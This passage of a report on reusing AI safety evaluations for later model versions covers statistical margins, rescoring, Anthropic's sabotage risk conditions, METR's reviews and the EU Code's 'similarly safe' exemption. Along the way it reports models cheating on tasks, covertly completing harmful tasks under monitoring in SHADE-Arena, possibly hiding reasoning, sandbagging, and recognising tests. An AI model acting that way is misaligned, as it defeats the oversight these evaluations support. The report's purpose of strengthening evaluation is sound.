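The worked example assumed 400 independent attempts. Many evaluations instead use, say, 40 tasks with ten attempts each, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as in METR's repeated runs. Statisticians often correct for this with a formula for the effective number of attempts, where *n* is the total, *m* is the number of attempts per task, and *r* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task:

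$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 attempts provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones. The upper limit on the increase then rises from 4.8 to about 10 points, and B fails.

This is probably too pessimistic when both versions attempt the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so part of the variation between tasks cancels out when the developer compares the versions. A better method is to calculate the change on each task and then see how much the average change varies across repeated random samples of whole tasks from the original 40. *Safety Under Scaffolding* resamples whole test cases this way.

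If each version attempts each task only once, McNemar's test is a standard way to compare them. It uses only the tasks on which the versions got different results. The developer should read those tasks in any case. If B fixes five of A's failures and introduces five new ones, the average stays the same, but one of the new failures may be much more dangerous than any that B fixed.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that examines results as they arrive. The user sets how much change to tolerate, and the test limits the risk of a false alarm even when the user checks the results repeatedly. In experiments on toxic language and translation, it detected changes with hundreds of prompts. This would suit a developer that wants to monitor B continuously. But limiting false alarms doesn't by itself limit the chance of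 missing a real change, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that B is within the margin.

### Looking for failures that the old tasks would miss

Anchor tasks can show that an old problem has become worse, but they can't reveal kinds of failure the original evaluator never tested for. They also become less trustworthy the more often a developer uses them, because the developer may keep whichever changes happen to score well.

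*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an updated system copies the correct decisions on every stored test case, and so passes every rerun, but is wrong about everything else. The paper also reports a milder failure in an experiment where an AI model repeatedly proposed changes to a system that analyses drug studies. In 4 of 20 runs, checking each change against a fixed set of simulated studies let through a version with too many errors.

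Evaluators should therefore draw new tasks after B's weights are final, so that nobody can have adjusted B to fit them. Some should be new examples of the original kinds of task. Others should test abilities that B has and A lacked, such as browsing the web or directing copies of itself. A random sample of 60 tasks has about a 95% chance of including at least one that exposes a fault affecting 5% of situations, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. Finding rarer faults takes many more tasks or testers who know where to look.

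Checking a safeguard claim also requires people to invent new attacks. Rerunning the old attacks is a useful minimum, because B shouldn't fail against an attack that A withstood. But a rerun takes minutes and doesn't show what experts would find in another six hours.

When the newer version fails a new test, it is worth running the test on the earlier version too. If the earlier version passes, the failure probably came from something that changed between the two. If it also fails, the original evaluation missed the problem, and anyone still relying on that evaluation for the earlier version needs to know.

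### Scoring the old transcripts again

All of these comparisons assume that the original scores were right. Evaluators can check this by rescoring a sample of the old transcripts without looking at the original scores. An AI judge can do this cheaply, but having experts read thousands of long transcripts could cost more than any other check. A sensible compromise is to have a model read everything and people check a random sample plus the difficult cases.

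For a safety claim, the most important transcripts to recheck are those the evaluator marked as safe. In the worked example, A's safeguards failed in 48 of 400 attempts and apparently held in the other 352. Suppose experts reread a random 100 of those 352 and find five with harmful help that the judge missed. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 18 failures across all 352, raising A's failure rate from 12% to more than 16%. A 5-point increase would then put B over the 20% limit, so the original margin would no longer be justified.

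If an AI judge scored the transcripts, the judge may also have a new version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats a new judge as a change in the measuring instrument, not in the standard. Suppose the old judge found failures in 12% of A's transcripts, and the new judge finds them in 16% of those same transcripts and 17% of B's. Then about 4 points of the 5-point increase came from the change of judge, and B is only about 1 point worse than A.

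The developer needs the same judge to score both model versions. It also needs to know which judge is more accurate, and agreement between judges doesn't establish that, since both may miss the same harmful answer. Rescoring also can't show how either version would respond to an attack that the evaluator never tried.

### Small changes that add up

A developer that releases a new version every two months may compare each with the one before. If it allows an increase of up to 2 points each time, the failure rate can rise from 12% to 22% in five releases without any comparison failing:

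$$12 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22$$

That is 10 points worse than the version the evaluator tested and above the 20% limit in the worked example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that a test that rules out a large change in one step doesn't limit how much smaller changes can add up over time. The developer should compare every release with the original version, as under Japan's certification scheme, and apply the original margin to the total change. Comparing each release with the one before it is still useful for finding which release caused a problem.

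Errors in the checks add up as well. Suppose every new version is slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of ten passes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Sun and colleagues avoid this by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all future updates, with each attempt getting a smaller share than the one before. In their experiments, the first update has at most about a 0.24% chance of wrongly passing, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%. The shares add up to at most 0.4%, however many updates follow. A rejected update also uses up its share, so a developer can't keep resubmitting the same version until it passes by chance.

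### When an updated system inherits a guarantee

Some updates need none of this testing because a proof limits what the update can do. Sun and colleagues worked this out for AI systems that make decisions from data, such as whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. They aim to keep the chance of a false approval to at most 5% for each decision where the right answer is no, even if the system keeps changing.

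They freeze each new version and run it on newly simulated studies in which approval would be wrong. The version goes into use only if the upper limit on its false-approval rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The chance that a worse version ever passes is at most 0.5%, including a small allowance for errors about the trusted method that they use for comparison. Even if such a version approved every drug, the total would stay at the target:

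$$0.0452 + (1 - 0.0452) \times 0.005 \approx 0.05$$

In the drug experiment, versions deployed without any checks had false-approval rates of up to 9.8%. With the full procedure, the highest rate was 4.5%, and the system's power to approve suitable drugs was 82% of what it would have been with the best valid update chosen every time.

Running new simulations for every small edit would take a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues also prove which kinds of update preserve the guarantee. The table lists the main kinds, with rough equivalents for AI safety that are not from their paper.

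| Update | Why the guarantee carries over | Rough equivalent for a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| It can't affect any decision | The same code runs on the same inputs | A new layout for reports |
| It replaces the model, but fixed software still confines the system to the same steps | The original check covered the worst choice among those steps | An agent that can only choose from a short list of harmless actions |
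| It sends more cases to a human | A referral is never a false approval | A filter that only blocks more answers |
| It approves only where a trusted method also approves | It can't make more false approvals than that method | A new filter that can block answers but can't release ones the old filter blocked |
| Anything else | The guarantee doesn't carry over without new simulations | Further training of a general-purpose model |

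A new set of weights can normally change anything, but the second row works because the software does all the calculations that enter a decision, and the model only chooses which calculation to run. If the system would be safe even with the worst possible choice, it doesn't matter which model chooses. Without such limits, replacing the model can make a system much less reliable. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing system whose false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark when its developers swapped Claude Sonnet 3.5 for Claude Haiku 3.5.

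### Why safety claims rarely meet the conditions

The guarantee needs a clear definition of an error and simulated cases with known right answers. A statistician can simulate thousands of drug studies in which approval would be wrong, but nobody can do the same for every way that a general-purpose model might help an attacker.

Simulated cases must also resemble real ones, and the system must not be able to tell the two apart. Sun and colleagues state this as a formal assumption, which fails when the system recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

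The number of runs required is another obstacle. Even a version that approves only what the trusted method approves needs about 1,400 simulated studies in each scenario for its first update. That is easy when a computer can run the statistics in a fraction of a second, but many of UK AISI's results on its cyber ranges are based on ten attempts.

The guarantee also covers only the scenarios in the simulations. Sun and colleagues prove that a version can pass every scenario and still approve almost everything when a factor that the scenarios held constant takes an extreme value. They therefore add scenarios whenever a version starts using a new kind of information. For AI models, new tools and longer memories would be comparable changes. In the drug experiment, the approved versions stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios outside the original set, and the worst reached 5.8%.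 That is encouraging, but those scenarios were still simulated drug studies, whereas attackers look for cases that the designers left out.

Some narrow safety claims might qualify. A developer could define a class of forbidden requests, generate new examples automatically, and limit how often a filter misses them. The guarantee would cover requests generated the same way, but not those a clever attacker would write. For a claim like "B can't break into company networks", the proof is more useful for identifying what is missing than as a guarantee.

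### Deciding whether to reuse, narrow or retest

A developer can combine the checks into one procedure. Rescoring comes before the anchor tasks because a mistake in the old scores could change the margin.

1. Check whether the weights and configuration are the same. If they are, reuse the result for the same claim. Safeguard claims still need new attacks from time to time.
2. If something has changed, work out whether it could make the problem worse. Reuse the result if there is a proof that it couldn't. If the change obviously affects the claim, as months of training on network attacks would, go straight to a new evaluation.
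3. Rescore a sample of the old transcripts. If the corrected result no longer supports the claim about A, retest. Otherwise, set the margin from the corrected figures.
4. Run the anchor tasks on B and on the version originally tested. Continue if the upper limit on the increase is inside the margin. Retest if even the lower limit is outside it. If the margin falls between the two limits, the test was too small to decide, so run a larger one or drop that part of the claim.
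5. Run new tasks and new attacks on B. If they reveal a serious failure, retest that area in full. If they don't, reuse the result for the uses and attackers that the old and new tests cover together.

When the weights have changed, the developer will probably most often be able to reuse the earlier result only for a narrower claim. For example, B might stay within the margin on undefended networks, while nobody has tested either version on defended ones. The developer can then say that the evidence about A still holds for undefended networks and that it has no evidence about defended ones. It should also say who ran the new checks.

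Sometimes the developer can't complete the procedure because A's weights or the original tasks no longer exist. It can still test B directly, but it can't measure how much B differs from A. In Reynolds's terms, a direct test of B may replace the older evidence instead of extending it. The developer no longer needs the old evaluation if the new test is thorough enough to support the claim alone, and citing the old evaluation doesn't make up for an inadequate new one.

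## Published rules that let one assessment cover later models

Under the procedure above, the developer builds B before deciding how much of the evaluation of A to keep. Publishing its conditions for keeping it beforehand would make the decision harder to skew. Anthropic did this for one of its risk assessments in 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a similar rule for companies that sign it.

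### Anthropic's conditions for covering a later model

In October 2025, Anthropic completed a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, and it probably had no dangerous goals that lasted across conversations. Anthropic also relied on its monitoring and security. Anthropic did the assessment itself, but METR reviewed it, and reusing it for a new version raises the same problems as reusing a third party's assessment.

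Anthropic wanted the argument to apply to later models, so it left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release. It also warned that the argument doesn't extend automatically, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It therefore listed 13 claims that the argument depends on and gave examples of what would put each one in doubt. Seven are about the models and the tests, and six are about the surroundings, such as Anthropic's security. These are the ones that matter most for a new version:

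| The argument depends on this | This would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model for misalignment | It deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to Opus 4's level | An experiment shows that such a model could get past the whole audit |
| The sabotage tests can detect dangerous skills | A new method cuts the failure rate on one of them to less than half of Opus 4's |
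| The model has no new abilities that could defeat the audit | Its reasoning improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Its skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines without a clear explanation |
| Progress is gradual | The model has at least five times the reinforcement learning of the last covered model, or gains worth five times the computing power |
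| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it in a risky setting |

The report may still cover a model that fails a condition, because Anthropic can investigate further. For example, after new fine-tuning, it can rerun part of the original audit. If the findings are no more worrying than those for Opus 4, Anthropic expects the report to cover the new model.

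Anthropic makes one exception to the rule about fine-tuning. A very small "patch" needs no new audit if it uses less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and Anthropic doesn't expect it to change the model's alignment. The 5% limit is easy to check, but it restricts the amount of training rather than its effect, and even small amounts of harmless data can weaken refusals. Most of the protection therefore comes from Anthropic's judgement about whether the patch will change alignment.

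The limit on sabotage skills is also looser than it looks. It applies, for example, to SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly complete a harmful task while being monitored. Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time when it could plan in a hidden scratchpad, so it failed 74% of the time. A new model would have to succeed more than 63% of the time to get below half that failure rate. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, so the limit there would be 50%. A model could therefore go from never succeeding to succeeding in 45% of attempts without crossing this limit. It would probably fail another condition by then, and Anthropic presents these conditions as examples, not a complete list.

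Anthropic also measures its two limits from different models. It measures the three months of progress from Opus 4, but the fivefold increase in training from the last model that the report covered. Two successive fourfold increases would therefore stay within the training limit, even though the total increase is sixteenfold. The limit measured from Opus 4 protects better against small changes that add up.

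### Why Opus 4.1 qualified and two newer models didn't

Anthropic worked through all 13 conditions for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4. For six of them, Anthropic wrote only that the release of Opus 4.1 changes nothing. This is reasonable, since most of the six concern the model's surroundings.

The conditions about the model needed new evidence. Before releasing Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran a shorter alignment audit using its automated auditor, its published tests for blackmail and similar behaviour, and SHADE-Arena. The audit found no major new concerns, and the model was no more capable on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic also expected the two models to behave alike because of how it had built Opus 4.1, and it described the overall improvement as moderate. The public version omits some details of that comparison.

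Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic suggests that a short audit of this kind might also include a review of the training data. Its entry for Opus 4.1 doesn't mention one, though Anthropic may have done one without reporting it. A review could have been useful, since Anthropic had noticed that a dataset was missing from the training of early Opus 4 snapshots only after those snapshots behaved badly.

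The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models were more likely than Opus 4 to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic judged that the report would need at least minor revisions to cover them.

The newer models fell outside the earlier assessment because the old evidence provided too little information about them. This doesn't mean that Anthropic considered them more dangerous. It describes both as progress towards more training aimed at alignment, and it had reduced the training pressure that might make their written reasoning misleading.

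The 13 conditions also don't list evaluation awareness separately, so Anthropic had to recognise that it undermined the claim about what the audit can detect. A developer that applied only the numerical limits might have accepted the earlier assessment as covering Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had already released all three models when it finished the report, so it knew which cases its conditions would have to classify. The exercise shows how such a rule works, but it is a weaker test than applying conditions to a model built after they were published.

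### What METR could check

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, and that it would also be low for other models that met the conditions. METR had read the unredacted report and an internal review by another team at Anthropic, and it could also speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's test of an early version of Opus 4. METR had estimated time horizons for both models, though not for this review.

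For Opus 4.1, METR's agreement rests partly on information that Anthropic removed from the public version. The removed passages include details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4 and an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it increases with better methods as well as more hardware. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep these details from competitors, but said they were the only redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

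METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the effective compute. Anthropic sent some details of its method and compared Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark with a projection from early in training. METR still couldn't directly verify the estimates, so outsiders who want to know whether the models were similar enough have to rely on METR, which relied on Anthropic for these figures. That is better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR could at least check whether the method made sense.

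Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, a claim that mattered for the original assessment. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. Harmless-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence of harmless goals. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and this slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion. It still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

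The correction shows why someone should recheck the original assessment before extending it. If METR hadn't asked, the mistaken answer would have supported the conclusion about Opus 4.1 and any other model Anthropic later brought under the same report.

### The assurance checklist

Anthropic gave its first answer about training pressure in an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR asked the company to confirm or deny with brief explanations. METR had used a similar one when it evaluated GPT-5. The assumptions are mostly things that an evaluator can't learn by sending prompts to a model. They include that:

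- Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on dangerous abilities.
- The model did no unusually large amount of hidden computation between the words it produced.
- Nobody had directly trained its written reasoning to look understandable or acceptable.
- No version had deliberately underperformed at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
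- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic hadn't withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with them. That is weak evidence, since one person can't know everything about how a company trains a model. Anthropic also said it had received no internal reports that it was breaking its safety policy on sabotage.

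The answers to these public questions are confidential. A future evaluator could ask the same questions about a later model, but couldn't tell which answers had changed unless Anthropic or METR shared the old ones. The old answers would therefore be useful to include in the records an evaluator leaves for its successor.

The checklist takes less work to repeat than most tests. A developer can answer the same questions for each new version, and any changed answer shows which old results may no longer hold. If B does much more hidden computation than A, for example, tests that relied on reading A's reasoning are weaker evidence about B. Repeating the checklist won't expose a lie or an honest mistake, such as the one Anthropic apparently made about training pressure, so an evaluator still has to ask follow-up questions.

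### How risk reports in 2026 treated later models

Anthropic then moved to rely less on old reports for its strongest models. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, partly to avoid difficult and subjective judgements about capabilities. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic first described the commitment as covering "all future models" above that level, then corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match its original promise. A model that Anthropic doesn't count as a frontier model may therefore not get its own report.

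The report on Opus 4.6 again listed the conditions under which it would cover other models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for all models that met them, because Anthropic had dropped the pilot's condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. The pilot's argument depended on this condition because another company might monitor the model less carefully. METR thought Anthropic still needed it. Without it, a later model could meet the listed conditions even if the argument against one route to catastrophe had become much weaker.

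METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how much could be inferred about Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5. Anthropic considered the two similar enough in training and capabilities that dangerous goals in the newer model were very unlikely. METR concluded from private information about the training and its own measurements that the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance.

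Some of METR's results support its caution. While measuring the models' time horizons, it found that Opus 4.5 cheated in 5 runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison is rigorous. It used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the time-horizon runs, so part of the increase may not be real. But to reuse evidence about Opus 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic would have to explain a difference like this.

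Even where METR agreed with Anthropic, it relied partly on evidence that wouldn't apply to a new model. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A successor has no such record on its release day, so anyone extending METR's conclusion to it would have to check whether the remaining evidence is enough.

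Something similar happened with a broader report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests after the release, and the absence of public reports of such automation, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work.

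METR endorsed the report's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but on other evidence. A later reader could easily miss this and treat the report's argument as sound because METR had agreed with the report. A developer that used the same survey and argument for its next model couldn't cite METR in support.

The phrase "or a less capable Anthropic model" sets a much simpler rule than the 13 conditions. It suits this claim because a weaker model should be worse at automating research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable. A ceiling on capability isn't enough for claims about a model's tendencies, since a weaker model can still be more deceptive. In the same February report, Anthropic separately assesses the alignment of variants such as Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

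METR also ties each review to a specific version of a report, so readers can tell which text it agreed with. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report as it stood on 11 February and again on 3 March, published both reviews, and promised another if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions. However, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not. METR hopes to limit future reviews by developers to removing confidential details.

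### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU's rule has a much wider reach than Anthropic's. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code dates from 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

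That chapter deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. By default, outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own staff. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) excuses a developer from the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

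To qualify as a "safe reference model", the earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment and been covered in a report that the EU's AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. A developer automatically meets this condition for models it built. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

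The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

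A developer can meet these conditions for one risk and not for another. If B is no better than A at biology but can now attack networks, the developer may skip the outside biological tests but not the cyber ones. For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so the developer can't combine one version's low scores with another's strong safeguards to make a reference.

The Code doesn't say how small "negligible" or "minor" is. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 200 benchmark questions correctly and the new one answers 63%. A difference of 3 points could easily be chance. But by the same calculation as in the worked example on safeguards, the upper limit on the true increase is about 11 points:

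$$0.03 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{200}} \approx 0.11$$

A developer might call this "within the margin of error", but Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. On a sensible reading, a small, noisy benchmark should make the exemption harder to get. The EU could not begin enforcing the underlying obligations until August 2026, so there has been little time to settle the question in practice.

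### Reference models that no outsider has tested

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference even if no outside evaluator examined it. If a new model gets similar scores, the developer can skip outside evaluation of that one too. No third-party evidence would then support the claim that both models are safe.

An outside test of the old model might not help, because the Code doesn't require the developer to consider the test's findings, except as a possible reason to judge the risk unacceptable. For example, Claude Opus 4 was on the market in time, although Apollo had advised against deploying an early snapshot and most of the evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem comes from Anthropic itself.

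This gap matters less with time because a company's newest flagship will rarely score as low as a model from before July 2025. The old models are therefore mainly useful as references for smaller and cheaper models.

A chain of comparisons could last longer. Suppose model B skips outside evaluation because it resembles model A. If B then becomes a reference model, model C can skip outside evaluation by resembling B, and minor gains can add up as they do when a developer compares each release only with the last. It is unclear whether the Code allows this. A reference model newer than the Code must have completed the "full" risk assessment, and the drafters refer elsewhere to the parts that a similarly safe model was exempt from. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that B never completed the full process. It would help if the Office said so, or required every comparison to go back to a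 model that outsiders had tested.

Lightweight benchmarks also miss many changes in behaviour. Compressed models can keep or improve their quality scores while refusing far less often, and a model can score no higher than its predecessor but lie more often. The third condition covers differences in tendencies and safeguards, but only those the developer knows about, so a developer that hasn't looked for any can truthfully say it knows of none.

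The developer's remaining duties make this less serious. The exemption removes only the outside evaluation, so the developer's own staff still have to test the model, including its tendencies. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. A developer that noticed a change like the one Anthropic saw in Haiku 4.5 would therefore have to consider it, regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

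A mistake could still go unnoticed for a long time, because the same status brings other exemptions. Developers must normally give outside evaluators free access to the released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also update their report on a top model at least every six months and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Once a developer decides that a model is similarly safe, the model is exempt from the outside access for the risk in question, and can be exempt from the regular updates and the summary. Outsiders therefore have less chance to check the developer's decision by testing the model.

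### When the developer can't find an evaluator

A developer may also skip outside evaluation if it has tried to appoint a qualified evaluator and failed. It has to search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. If the search fails, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

An exemption like this seems necessary, since few groups can run some of these tests and a developer can't force any of them to take the work. Without it, the closure of one specialist evaluator could block every new model from every company. But a developer could make its own search fail by offering too little money or imposing confidentiality terms that serious evaluators refuse. The Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, time and resources once they start, but doesn't require developers to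 promise these in the public call.

The early search matters because a search and an evaluation of 20 business days each would together take about eight weeks, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just over ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A developer that began searching when the model was nearly finished would have to delay the release or claim the exemption.

An old evaluation of A by a group that has since closed may reduce the developer's uncertainty about B. But it doesn't count as an outside evaluation of B, and the developer still has to explain to the AI Office why there wasn't one. The Code gives no method for deciding how much extra caution this calls for. A developer could make its choice easier to check by setting a stricter limit in advance, such as a lower benchmark score at which it would withhold the model.

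### The argument for exempting some models

Samwald and colleagues base these exemptions on proportionality. They argue that scrutiny should match the risk and that developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate. This is a good argument when evaluators have more models than they can assess.

Suppose the companies that sign the Code release ten models in a year, and an outside evaluation takes one team 20 business days for each of the four risks. Testing every model would take 800 team-days, or more than three teams working all year. If seven of the ten are cheaper or slightly altered versions of models that outsiders have already tested, exempting them leaves 240 team-days, which one team could almost manage in a year. Evaluators could then spend longer on the three models that might do something new. These numbers are invented, and real evaluations vary a lot.

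The Code also gives the AI Office ways to catch misuse of the exemption. The developer must justify in its report why the reference model was safe and why the new one is similar. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. No regulator oversees Anthropic's rule, though METR's review served some of the same purpose.

This works best for risks that depend mainly on capability. A small model that is worse at biology than one outsiders have already tested probably doesn't need another month of biological testing. For loss of control, which depends largely on a model's tendencies, Anthropic's rule is better because it requires at least a short alignment audit of nearly every new model. The AI Office could combine the two fairly easily by accepting lightweight benchmarks for biological and cyber risks, and asking for selected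 behavioural tests to be repeated before it agrees that a model is no more likely to escape control than an earlier one.

Developers' reports to the AI Office must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. Anthropic did something similar with its 13 claims. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. Further training, new tools and a larger reasoning budget also require an update if they materially change what the model can do. The developer must finish the new assessment before releasing any such change it makes deliberately. Precise conditions would give an outside evaluator, or a successor to one, something definite to check.

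### Audits on a calendar

Both rules rely on the developer to notice that something has changed. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, whether or not the developer has noticed a change. The EU Code also puts some duties on a fixed schedule, with updates every six months for the most capable models and a yearly review of the developer's general safety framework.

A fixed audit date is useful when the model stays the same but the world changes. If someone discovers a new way past a filter, the developer may not realize that it affects an evaluation from the previous spring. A fixed date also limits how long a wrong decision to reuse a result can last. If such decisions are spread evenly through the year, an annual audit comes six months later on average, and never more than a year later.

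Annual audits can't replace a check before each release. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 within about eight months. An annual audit that examined only the current model could miss most of these, and one held in June would have provided little evidence about Opus 5, which came out in July.

An auditor could use the published rules to check a developer's decisions to rely on older evaluations. The auditor could list every version the developer released during the year, pick several that relied on an older evaluation, and see whether they met the published conditions. It could pay particular attention to small patches and "minor" gains, where the developer has the most discretion, and compare the latest version with the one that outsiders originally tested.

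METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) takes a related approach, assessing companies instead of single models. It examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. An assessment of a company doesn't expire when the company replaces one model, since much of it concerns how people use and supervise AI there. But it is less specific, so the developer still needs evidence about a particular new version to establish that the version can't break into networks.
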